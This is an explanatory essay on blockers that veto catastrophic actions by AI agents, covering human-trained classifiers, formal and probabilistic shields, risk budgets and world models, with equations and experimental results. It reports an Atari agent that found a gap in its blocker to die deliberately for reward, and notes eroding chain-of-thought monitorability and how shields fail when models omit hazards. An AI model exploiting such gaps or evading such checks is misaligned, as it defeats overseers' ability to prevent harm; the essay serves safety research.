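# Formal shields and verified world models as blockers of catastrophic actions that humans cannot assess

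## Why a blocker is wanted when people cannot judge the action

A catastrophe blocker sits between an AI agent and the world and vetoes only those actions that would lead to catastrophe. The idea comes from research on machines that learn by trial and error, where the worry was that a single error could do unacceptable harm. At first, a human did the vetoing. Agents now produce work that people cannot check in the time they have, so researchers have proposed computing the veto instead, using two mathematical descriptions, one of what counts as catastrophe and one of how the world responds to the agent. Whether such a blocker works depends at least as much on these descriptions as on the system that applies them.

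### Agents, rewards and catastrophes

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying things and receiving a score. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the terms with a delivery drone. The *agent* is the program that steers the drone. The *state* is the drone's situation, which in the paper's simplified version is the map square it occupies. An *action* is a move north, east, south or west, though wind may push the drone off course. After each action, the environment returns an observation of the new state and a *reward*, a number that is higher when things go better. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and learning means adjusting the policy to collect as much reward as possible on average. The same terms apply to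 an agent that writes software, where the state is the contents of the files and an action is an edit or a command.

Reinforcement learning is attractive because nobody has to write the policy by hand, but this also means that an agent that starts with no knowledge learns that an action is bad by taking it. Even if a designer attaches a huge penalty to collisions, a drone has to collide before it can learn from the penalty.

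People can tolerate most mistakes, but in *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano (2016) distinguished events so bad that people will not accept even one. He scored a learner on the probability that it ever fails catastrophically and on the reward it collects if it does not. The learner's target is the reward of the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. A self-driving car that drives very slowly during its first weeks scores poorly on reward but well on avoiding catastrophe.

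Forbidding only catastrophes is a much weaker requirement than full alignment, which would mean that the agent pursues what its overseers (the people responsible for it) want in everything it does. A blocker does not try to change the agent's aims. It only has to judge whether an action would be catastrophic, not whether it is wise or efficient. The agent itself may be clumsy or have goals its developers never intended. A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that avoiding catastrophes needed to be a separate goal, since even a fairly weak agent that accepted human correction would know enough to avoid them in practice. That may be true, but a blocker is of most interest when nobody can be sure that the agent accepts correction.

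Another comment on the post raises a harder problem. Christiano assumed that some policy exists which never ends in catastrophe, whatever the environment does. No such policy exists if the environment can do anything and catastrophes are defined by outcomes alone, because an earthquake can flatten a city however carefully the agent behaves. Fixing this requires either limiting what the environment can do or judging the agent's decision by whether it would foreseeably cause harm. Both fixes need a world model, which is a statement of what may follow from an action. Even the simplest catastrophe blocker relies on one, though it may exist only in the head of the person watching.

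### A blocker trained on human vetoes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues built the best-known early blocker in *Trial without Error* (2017). They counted an action as catastrophic if the human overseer found it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, and did not try to define catastrophe formally.

Their agents played Atari video games, slowed down so that a person could keep up. At every step a human overseer, a role filled by two of the authors, saw the state and the action the agent proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The software stored each state and action, labeled by whether the overseer had blocked the action. After about four and a half hours, the authors stopped the game and trained a classifier, a neural network that sorts inputs into categories, to imitate the overseer's decisions.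 They set its threshold to make missed catastrophes less likely, even if that meant blocking some harmless actions. The classifier then permanently replaced the overseer, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the experiments defined one for each game. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the blocker reduced deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not eliminate them.

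Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a large negative reward for each catastrophe but no blocking, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. Once an agent had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, it no longer experienced the penalty, and the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic move kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. A blocker that is always active avoids this problem. The classifier used as the blocker in Pong also stopped every catastrophe by agents it was not trained on, including one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

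Road Runner shows what happens when the catastrophes are more varied and the agent gains by causing them. By dying at the right moment, an agent can repeat part of the first level, where points come more easily than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames the agent found another: it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. Nothing in the training data looked much like this, and deaths climbed almost to the level of an agent with no blocker. The agent did this without intent, because ordinary trial and error amounts to a search for gaps in the blocker whenever exploiting them increases the agent's reward.

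Then there is the cost of the overseer's time, for which the authors give a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time the person spends watching, t the time to judge one observation, ρ the number of observations the person must watch for each attempted catastrophe, and N the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But ρ was low only because an agent that has just started learning makes mistakes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000 and the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days, so training a blocker takes longer the better the agent behaves. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, the paper's estimate was a year or more of labour. At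 Pong's 0.8 seconds a frame, it would be about two and a half years of nonstop watching.

Later work has partly addressed both weaknesses. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes a classifier that filters a language model's output for a kind of catastrophe defined for the study. Training the classifier on examples that people had devised to fool it roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 20 minutes to 44 without software help and from 13 to 26 with it, though they still found failures. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a learned agent decide when to intervene and keeps a person as a backstop. It describes earlier systems as generally leaving the monitoring, timing and correction to the operator.

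### Where imitation breaks down

Labour and robustness are engineering problems that more work may solve. The deeper difficulty is that every label came from a person who could see what was wrong.

Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that they call locally avoidable, meaning that a player can avert them by changing course just before they happen. In Pong, the overseer had to notice that the paddle was near the bottom of the screen and push it up, which takes no skill at the game. Losing a point may not be locally avoidable, because the decisive error can come hundreds of frames earlier, and spotting it requires a real understanding of the game.

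If the overseer approves a catastrophic action, the action goes into the training data as safe, and a perfect imitator will approve it too. More data of the same kind only makes the imitator copy the error more faithfully. The repair in Road Runner shows how much the classifier depends on correct labels. After the early failure, the researchers spent 20 minutes looking through 20,000 frames for mistakes and retrained the classifier, and deaths fell by a factor of 20. They could do that because a mislabelled frame looks wrong to anyone who checks it. People cannot correct a mistake they cannot recognise, and waiting to see how the action turns out means letting the catastrophe happen.

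Christiano pointed out in 2016 that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. Here, an action is beyond human assessment when the overseers cannot work out its consequences in the time they have. This can happen for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

An action can be too large for a person to judge. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini (2026) describes having 16 AI agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, without active human intervention, they produced 100,000 lines. A programmer can understand any one of those lines, but reading them all at ten seconds each would take about seven working weeks, and a dangerous flaw may lie in how two distant passages interact. More readers or more time would help,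 at least in principle.

An action can be short enough to read in full and still be in a form people cannot interpret. DNA sequences, for example, are written in four letters, and a gene of a thousand letters fits on half a page. But a person who reads every letter learns almost nothing about what the molecule does in a body, however long they study it. The overseer needs a tool that shows what effects the sequence would have.

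People can understand a whole plan and still be unable to judge it if its effects are indirect. For example, a trading agent might propose to sell one asset and buy another in instalments over a month. The plan is short, and each trade is ordinary. Any harm would come from how other traders respond and then from what their lenders do, which a reader cannot predict from the plan.

Real actions can combine these difficulties, as when a long program also moves markets. A tool that reads faster helps only with size, and people could easily mistake progress there for progress on the other two.

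### Judging the rules instead of the action

People can also try to catch bad actions by reading the reasoning a language model writes before it acts, but this method is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are eroding. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this trend will continue as models get better at reasoning without writing and gain more control over what they write.

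In the proposal under test, people instead write and approve a specification, which states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, and a world model, which describes what may happen when the agent acts. They do this once, and a machine then checks each action against both, so no person needs to understand the action. Two families of designs work this way. Shields compute which actions leave the agent able to stay safe. In guaranteed safe AI, a verifier establishes that an action meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does not.

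In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make an economic argument for formal verification. A developer who relies on testing has to pay for the tests again with each new system. A good specification and a working method of verification could be reused for later systems at much lower cost, so developers would be less tempted to skip them. For actions that humans cannot assess, the more important argument is that rules can be far simpler than the behaviour they govern. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are less complex than a policy that plays it well. A person who cannot judge whether a grandmaster's move is good can still say with certainty whether it is legal.

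Unlike chess, the world does not come with its rules. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its world model, so if the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield cannot prevent the resulting harm. The same holds for any blocker that relies on a world model. If a drone's model contains buildings but no cranes, the drone can fly into a crane even though its flight was proved safe in the model. People therefore have to judge the specification and the model instead of the action, and whether they can audit those is a separate question.

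### Two cases: a power grid and a DNA order

One example of the difficulties is an agent that controls part of an electricity grid, where supply and demand have to match from moment to moment and the catastrophe is a wide blackout. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing. The people in charge don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep fossil-fuel plants ready as a precaution, even when renewable power is available.

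An agent could run the grid with thinner margins and coordinate the many small devices at its edge that no central controller can dispatch one by one. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project works on learning agents for such devices and says that industry has not adopted them because they lack safety guarantees. The project is funded by ARIA, a British public research agency. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave grid balancing as an example of a job for a "gatekeeper", a system that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits. ARIA now expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The grid is still a good test because it is close to the best case for a computed veto. Engineers already define safe operation as numerical limits on frequency, voltage and the load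 on each line, and they know the physics that connects a command to those quantities. Human overseers cannot keep up, mostly because of the grid's size and speed.

The other agent does biological research and orders synthetic DNA. Most of its orders are harmless and some are valuable, but a very few might supply part of a dangerous pathogen, and a veto is useless once the DNA has arrived. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a blocker for almost exactly this case. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins and to accept those with beneficial uses, so a blocker that refused everything would fail. Its world model is the relationship between molecular structure and disease, which covers a large part of biology. No short set of equations predicts what illness a sequence might cause.

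## How a shield is computed

Shields come from hardware design, where engineers often cannot prove that a complex chip meets all its requirements. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small extra circuit that corrects the chip's output whenever it would break one of a few critical rules. Its example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may be complex, with sensors for cars and links to other junctions, but the critical rules are short. The two roads never both have green, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A program can build the shield from these rules without examining the controller's internal design.

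Bloem and colleagues required two properties of a shield. *Correctness* means that the controller and the shield together always obey the rules. *Minimum interference* means that the shield changes the controller's output only when it must, and as little as possible. A shield that always showed red to both roads would be correct but would let no traffic through. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied both requirements to reinforcement learning, with a learning agent in place of the chip.

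### From a rule to a set of unsafe states

The computation starts from a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process. This lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on what happened earlier. In the delivery-drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, a drone that flies north from map square 4A reaches 4B with probability p, and the wind carries it diagonally into a building at 5B with probability 1 − p. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the delivery address.

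The rule comes next, written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In the most common version, G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. It must never run dry or overflow, and its inflow valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. With one step per second, the limits on the water level are

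G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

where ∧ means "and". The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. A matching line sets the same rule for opening.

Shields normally enforce *safety properties*, which are rules whose violations always show up within a finite sequence of events. For example, "the drone never hits a building" is a safety property, but "the drone eventually arrives" is not, because however long the drone has flown, it might still arrive. A ban on catastrophes fits this restriction well.

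No water level or valve position violates the valve rule by itself, because whether the agent may close the valve depends on how long ago it opened. Software therefore translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that records as much of the past as the rule requires and moves to an error state when the rule is broken. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. Pairing these with 100 one-litre bands of water level gives 600 combinations. An error state and a state for behaviour that the model excludes bring the total to 602. Breaking the rule then means reaching the error state, however complicated the rule is.

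### A game against the environment

To get an absolute guarantee, the software discards the probabilities and keeps only the list of possible outcomes. It then treats the problem as what computer scientists call a safety game, played against an opponent who wants the agent to fail. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks any outcome the model allows, and the agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. This method treats a very unlikely disaster the same as a likely one, which can make the shield too cautious, but it works even when nobody has enough data to estimate probabilities.

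The software solves the game by searching backwards from disaster:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent has a reply that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

Suppose the drone in square 4A can fly only north or east. If it flies north, the wind may push it into the building at 5B. If it flies east, it hits the building regardless of the wind. So 4A is dangerous, although the drone has not crashed yet. The next round adds squares from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, and the round after that adds those three steps away. The search takes time proportional to the size of the model.

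The unmarked states form the *winning region*. In each of them, the agent has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie inside the region. The shield permits exactly these actions, so an agent that starts in the region and takes only permitted actions never leaves it.

In the water tank example, the backward search lets the shield block actions that break no rule immediately but could lead to a violation later. Suppose the tank holds three litres and the valve has been open long enough that the agent may close it. The valve would then have to stay closed for three seconds, while up to a litre a second may flow out, so the tank could run dry. The shield therefore blocks closing the valve. It also blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six litres could flow in before the valve may close again, and the level is known only to within a litre,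 so the tank could overflow. Saunders and colleagues tested their blocker only on catastrophes that a player could avert at the last moment. A shield can also block a decisive error made long before the disaster, provided the model covers all the steps in between.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields interfere as little as possible given the model. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, taking that action would create a real chance of a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. To have the shield block fewer actions, its designers must supply a more precise model or accept some risk.

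### Blocking before or after the agent chooses

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step and lets it choose among them. This only works with learning algorithms that accept such a list. A *post-shield* takes each action the agent proposes and either passes it on or replaces it with a safe one. It works with any agent, including one that has already been trained.

Post-shielding can make learning harder. When the shield replaces an action, the training program needs a rule for which action to credit with the reward. If it credits the action the agent proposed, the agent may never stop proposing unsafe actions. If it penalises that action, the agent tends to learn to avoid it, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list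 of actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, so it overrides the agent less often.

For actions beyond human assessment, post-shielding is probably the more useful arrangement, since overseers may receive the agent as a finished product.

In small early experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues computed each shield in under seven seconds. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while one without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training. In a maze of 18 by 5 squares modelled on Pac-Man, the shielded agent avoided the ghost and cleared the maze from the first episode onwards.

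### When some risk is unavoidable

Often no shield can guarantee safety against every possible outcome. Sensors sometimes fail, and if the imaginary opponent can make them fail at any time, there may be no winning region. Probabilistic shields therefore take into account how likely each outcome is and permit actions whose risk is low enough.

Let x(s, h) be the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps, starting from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. If s is not unsafe and no steps remain, it is 0. Otherwise

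x(s, h) = minimum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × x(s′, h − 1)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and Σ adds up over all possible next states s′. The sum is the risk of taking action a and then behaving as safely as possible. The minimum is the risk of the safest action. Software starts with zero steps remaining and fills in the values for one step, two steps and so on up to h. The shield then permits an action if its risk is at most a chosen limit, ε.

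For the drone in square 4A, flying east has a risk of 1. Flying north has a risk of p × x(4B, h − 1) + (1 − p). If p is 0.95 and 4B is completely safe, the risk of flying north is 0.05, so a shield with ε = 0.05 permits the move and one with ε = 0.03 blocks it.

Designers usually limit the horizon h, because an event with even a tiny chance at every step becomes almost certain over unlimited time. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting it to the length of the mission or the life of the battery. Without a limit, the software repeats the calculation until the values settle. The values rise towards the true risk, so a program that stops early underestimates it. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the risk, so *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses algorithms that calculate one.

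The first probabilistic shields for reinforcement learning, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), limited each action's risk relative to that of the safest action available. With the limit's parameter set to 0.5, for example, an action could be up to twice as risky as the safest. This always leaves the agent at least one action, but the shield permits very dangerous actions when even the safest one is very risky.

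### Two experiments with drones

Könighofer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on delivery drones in simulated grids, using pre-shields in each case.

In the first experiment, the agent had to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone. The researchers modelled the second drone as an adversary trying to collide with the agent, so the guarantee held however that drone flew. The agent received a reward for reaching its target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but it collided many times while learning. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time, because the shield handled the hardest part, avoiding the other drone.

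The second experiment replaced the other drone with wind. In each square, the wind had its own direction and a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The researchers compared an unshielded agent with agents behind three shields, which all had a horizon of 20 steps but set ε to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap where the risk of a crash was relatively high. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the agents still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With ε at 0, the agent flew all the way round them and earned a lower reward.

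Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes during training, as expected, but the two agents allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed none. This suggests that a small tolerance for risk can make a shield much more usable. That tolerance may be worthwhile for a drone carrying a package, but when the risk is a catastrophe, overseers also need to know the total risk the agent can run, which ε does not specify.

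### How permitted risks add up

Könighofer and colleagues use a model with five states, S0 to S4, to illustrate the problem. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which has a 0.1 chance of causing disaster. The specification limits the probability of disaster over four steps to 0.1, so the agent may take B at most once.

At the first step, the shield calculates the risk of B as 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The zero is there because an agent that survives could take A from then on. The risk is within the limit, so the shield permits B. At the second step the calculation starts afresh and gives the same answer, and so do the third and fourth. An agent that takes B every time survives with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Its probability of disaster is therefore

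1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

which is more than three times the limit. Each decision was within the rules, because each time a safe continuation existed. The agent just never followed it.

A smaller ε helps only for a while. If the agent takes a fresh risk of one in a thousand at each of 1,000 steps, the total risk is about 63%. An agent will do this if the risky action earns more reward, even if it isn't malicious.

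The authors consider two alternatives. One is never to permit B, which works in this example but in other models can block every action even though a safe policy exists. The other is to permit B only if the agent has not already taken it. They regard this as conservative and hard to compute, and note that it restricts an agent because of past risks that caused no harm. They prefer to judge each step without counting earlier risks. That is defensible if the aim is to keep a robot safe while it learns. For catastrophes, the relevant measure is the probability that one ever happens, so the shield has to account for the risks the agent has already taken.

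### Keeping the total within the limit

The simplest way to keep the total risk within its limit is to divide that limit among the steps. The proof in *RECREG* (2026) relies on the fact that the probability of disaster over many steps is at most the sum of the risks allowed at each step. If designers split a limit of 0.1 equally over four steps, each step gets 0.025 and the shield never permits B, even though the total limit would allow the agent to take B once.

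Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall make the risk budget part of the state. The agent starts with a budget q equal to the overall risk limit. Before each action, it assigns a new budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed q. Each budget must also be at least as large as the upper bound on the unavoidable risk from that state, and this bound is 1 for a disaster state.

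In the five-state example, the agent starts with a risk budget of q = 0.1. If it takes B, the possible disaster uses up 0.1 × 1, so an agent that survives has no budget left and can only take A. If it takes A, it keeps the whole 0.1 for later. With a limit of 0.2, it could take B twice, for a total risk of 0.19, but not a third time. The total risk is proven to stay within the limit during both training and use.

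To achieve this precision, the method needs the safety-relevant probabilities in advance. The agent also has to learn how to use its budget, so overseers cannot simply attach the shield to an agent that has already been trained. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) removes the need for a known model by learning to estimate the risk, but its guarantee holds only on average and is weaker when the estimate is less accurate.

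In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that for any risk limit between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both always keep the total risk within the limit and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. When the limit is zero, the classical shield does both.

The proof uses a small example. Suppose the risk limit is 0.5, and a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each offering a safe action and one that is certain to cause disaster. An agent that would choose disaster in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 0.5, which is within the limit. An agent that would choose it in both has a risk of 1. When an agent picks the disastrous action in one room, the shield cannot tell what it would have done in the other. If the shield allows the action in both rooms, the total risk can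 reach 1. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that would have chosen disaster only there and was therefore within the limit. So once some risk is acceptable, a shield cannot always enforce the limit without also interfering with agents that stay within it.

Heck and colleagues therefore built shields that keep the total within the limit but give the agent less freedom. The software starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then adds exceptions one at a time, each permitting a particular action after a particular history, as long as the worst agent the shield would allow stays within the limit. Which exceptions it adds depends on the order in which it tries them.

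In one simulated drone delivery, an agent that ignored safety had a 24% chance of crashing, above the 20% limit. A classical shield removed the risk but permitted only 21% of the agent's choices. A shield that checked each step separately permitted nearly all of them and left the risk at 24%. The new shield, built from a log of the agent's behaviour, permitted 66% of choices with a total risk of 20%. A version built during operation permitted 54% with a risk of 16%.

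On a model with fewer than 2,000 states, the version built during operation handled about 700 decisions a second and used about 430 megabytes of extra memory, while the classical shield handled 2,700 and used two megabytes. The version built during operation also blocks any risky choice the first time it comes up and can permit it only in a later episode. That is tolerable for a drone that flies the same route every day, but an agent doing original work rarely repeats its history exactly. Heck and colleagues also tried shields that ignore history, which needed less data to generalise but were often much more restrictive.

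### What the guarantee covers

A shield with an absolute guarantee ensures that the system never reaches an unsafe state, on these conditions:

- The system starts inside the winning region.
- The model is an over-approximation, which means that it allows at least everything the real environment can do.
- The shield receives the correct current state, or at least the features of it that the model uses.
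- Every action passes through the shield, and the system carries out what the shield puts out.

None of these conditions concerns the agent. The proof holds even if the agent is brilliant, badly trained or hostile, because it covers every sequence of actions the agent could propose. This is the main appeal of using a shield for actions that humans cannot assess. But the proof guarantees only that the system avoids states the specification marks as unsafe, so it does not rule out a catastrophe that nobody marked.

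The extra state in the water-tank model covers cases where the model is wrong. If the environment does something the model excludes, such as draining two litres in a second, the game moves to this state and the agent counts as having won, because software cannot plan for events outside its model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a violation can occur only after the model has turned out to be wrong. Operators could treat entry into the extra state as an alarm, but the guarantee would no longer hold by then.

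A probabilistic shield that evaluates each step separately gives a weaker guarantee. After every permitted action, the agent can still continue in a way that keeps the risk within ε over the chosen horizon, but the shield doesn't require it to do so. A shield that tracks a risk budget does limit the total risk. Both kinds need accurate probabilities, which are harder to get than a complete list of what is possible.

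If the system starts outside the winning region, there may be no safe action, and no shield can give the absolute guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical answer is to relax the safety requirement if possible. Inside the region, an absolute shield can always offer a safe action unless the model fails.

A probabilistic shield can run out of safe actions even when the model is perfect. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of leading to a state where disaster is 90% likely whatever the agent does next, and is otherwise harmless. Its risk is 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, so a shield with a limit of ε = 0.05 permits it. If the agent reaches that state, every available action has a 90% risk, which is above the limit. Designers therefore have to provide a fallback, such as braking or landing. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software in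 which, when no action is within the limit, the pre-shield offers the agent whichever actions have the lowest risk, even if that risk is 90%.

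## Shields for large action spaces and software agents

The backward search used to build a shield takes time proportional to the size of the model, but that size grows exponentially with the number of things the model includes. On a grid of 100 squares, one drone can be in 100 positions, two drones in 10,000 combinations of positions, and six drones in a trillion. Each additional feature that matters for safety, such as battery charge or wind, multiplies the total again. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, and real applications may need far more. For an agent that writes software, the number of possible actions also grows very quickly.

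### Shrinking the model

The obvious remedy is to leave out whatever does not affect safety. Users of Pranger and Könighofer's software do this by hand. They write a reduced model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, and a function that maps each observation of the real environment to a state of the reduced model. The software can generate the model itself for a set of small grid worlds, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that elsewhere this step depends on the problem and can take considerable effort. If the user leaves out a feature that affects safety, the computation will not reveal the mistake.

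Speed, temperature and voltage pose a different problem, because they can take infinitely many values. Engineers can cut the range into bands, like the one-litre bands of the water tank, but narrow bands add states and wide ones make the shield cruder. Another option is a logic that handles numbers directly. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, illustrate it with an environment that supplies a whole number x at each step and a system that answers with a number y. There are two rules:

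- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x.

The method replaces the three comparisons (x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x) with true-or-false variables. It then works out which combinations the system can still produce for a given x. For example, y can be larger than x without exceeding 9 only if x is below 9. This leaves three distinct cases, in which x is below 9, exactly 9, or at least 10. An ordinary shield computation can treat these as three possible moves by the environment, even though x has infinitely many values. In this example, the system can satisfy the rule by answering 10 every time. The approach suits rules with few comparisons, since each new comparison can double the number of combinations.

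A shield that observes only part of the state must account for every state consistent with its observations. Planning under these conditions is hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can still be safe if it permits only some of the safe actions, though it then blocks other safe actions unnecessarily. Most verification problems are also undecidable when several agents each make their own decisions. Researchers have nevertheless built shields for such groups, some centralized and some divided among the agents.

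### Looking a few steps ahead

An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of memory, which can hold about 10^308 different contents. That is too many states to search backwards, and each game's rules are only implicit in its code. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) therefore did not compute the winning region. Before each move, their shield ran the game's emulator forward from the current state and blocked any action that had no safe continuation over the next few steps.

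They wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games and first tested leading agents without a shield. Twenty-four of the rules were broken by every agent, and only four were broken by none. For example, every agent let the gun overheat in the game Assault, which a player can always avoid by not firing for a moment. They then gave two agents a shield that looked five steps ahead, without retraining them. Both agents kept the rules that a player can always obey by reacting within the last ten frames before a violation.

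The shield couldn't enforce most of the other rules. One agent broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, with or without the shield, and the other broke 21. In Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the bad throw. The console has 18 possible actions, so looking five steps ahead can involve up to 1.9 million continuations, and looking 300 steps ahead can involve about 10^376. Giacobbe and Kroening save time by trying the agent's own plan first and searching for alternatives only if it fails, but the worst case is still exponential. When the search finds no safe continuation, their shield allows the agent's chosen action, which would be an unsuitable default for a shield meant to block catastrophes.

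This shield also used the emulator as its world model, so the model and the environment were the same program. Few other shields will have this advantage.

### Planning inside a learned model

Where no simulator exists, a neural network can learn one from experience by predicting what follows each action. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a shield that simulates the near future in a learned model called DreamerV2. The method also trains a backup policy to keep the agent safe, and networks called critics to estimate the danger beyond the last simulated step. The shield samples some possible futures instead of checking them all, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

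*RECREG*, a recovery-based method from 2026, gives this idea stronger mathematical support. It trains a task policy to collect reward and a backup policy only to avoid violations. Before each action, it estimates the risk if the agent takes that action and the backup policy then takes over permanently. If the risk is below the limit for that step, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The proof holds for any task policy, provided the backup policy is safe enough from the starting state. The backup policy doesn't have to be the safest one possible.

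If the designers know the probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. If the software estimates them from experience, the proof needs two more assumptions. The first is that danger always shows up within some fixed number of steps, H, just as a submarine that fails to surface runs out of oxygen within a known time. The second is that the estimated probabilities for every state and action are within ε′/H of the true ones, where ε′ is a small margin of error. With a margin of 0.01 and 30 steps, the estimates can be off by at most 1/3,000.

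The proof shows that the estimates will very probably be this good once the agent has tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

(H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A| × |S| / δ)

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and δ the accepted chance that the estimates are wrong. For a model with 1,000 states, the first two factors alone come to nine billion. That is a worst-case figure, and far fewer tries may do in practice. A more basic obstacle is that "every action in every state" includes the actions that cause the disaster. In a simulator this is no trouble. Where a single catastrophe is unacceptable, nobody can collect the data that the guarantee requires. *RECREG* can also learn the risk directly, without a model, and then the proof promises convergence only as experience grows without limit.

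In a simplified Pac-Man game, the safety limit allowed violations in 1% of episodes. Given the true probabilities, *RECREG* kept violations to 0.3%, and the agent earned nearly the full reward. With an estimated model, violations rose to 1.6% and the agent earned only about a sixteenth as much. With the risk learned directly, the agent earned most of the reward but committed violations in 10.6% of episodes. In most of the other small environments, *RECREG* met its limit or came close.

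The more ambitious tests used DreamerV3, a learned model whose only input is screen pixels. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and in Safety Gym, a simulated robot drives past hazards to a series of goals. The table gives violation rates for an agent with no shield, for AMBS (an older shield that also plans in a learned model) and for *RECREG*.

| Test | No shield | AMBS | *RECREG* |
|---|---|---|---|
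| Seaquest: surface only with a diver, keep enough oxygen, avoid hits | 0.053% | 0.042% | 0.044% |
| Seaquest: surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver | 0.18% | 0.020% | 0.025% |
| Safety Gym: PointGoal1 | 5.6% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Safety Gym: PointGoal2 | 18.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Safety Gym: CarGoal1 | 8.4% | 0.55% | 0.37% |

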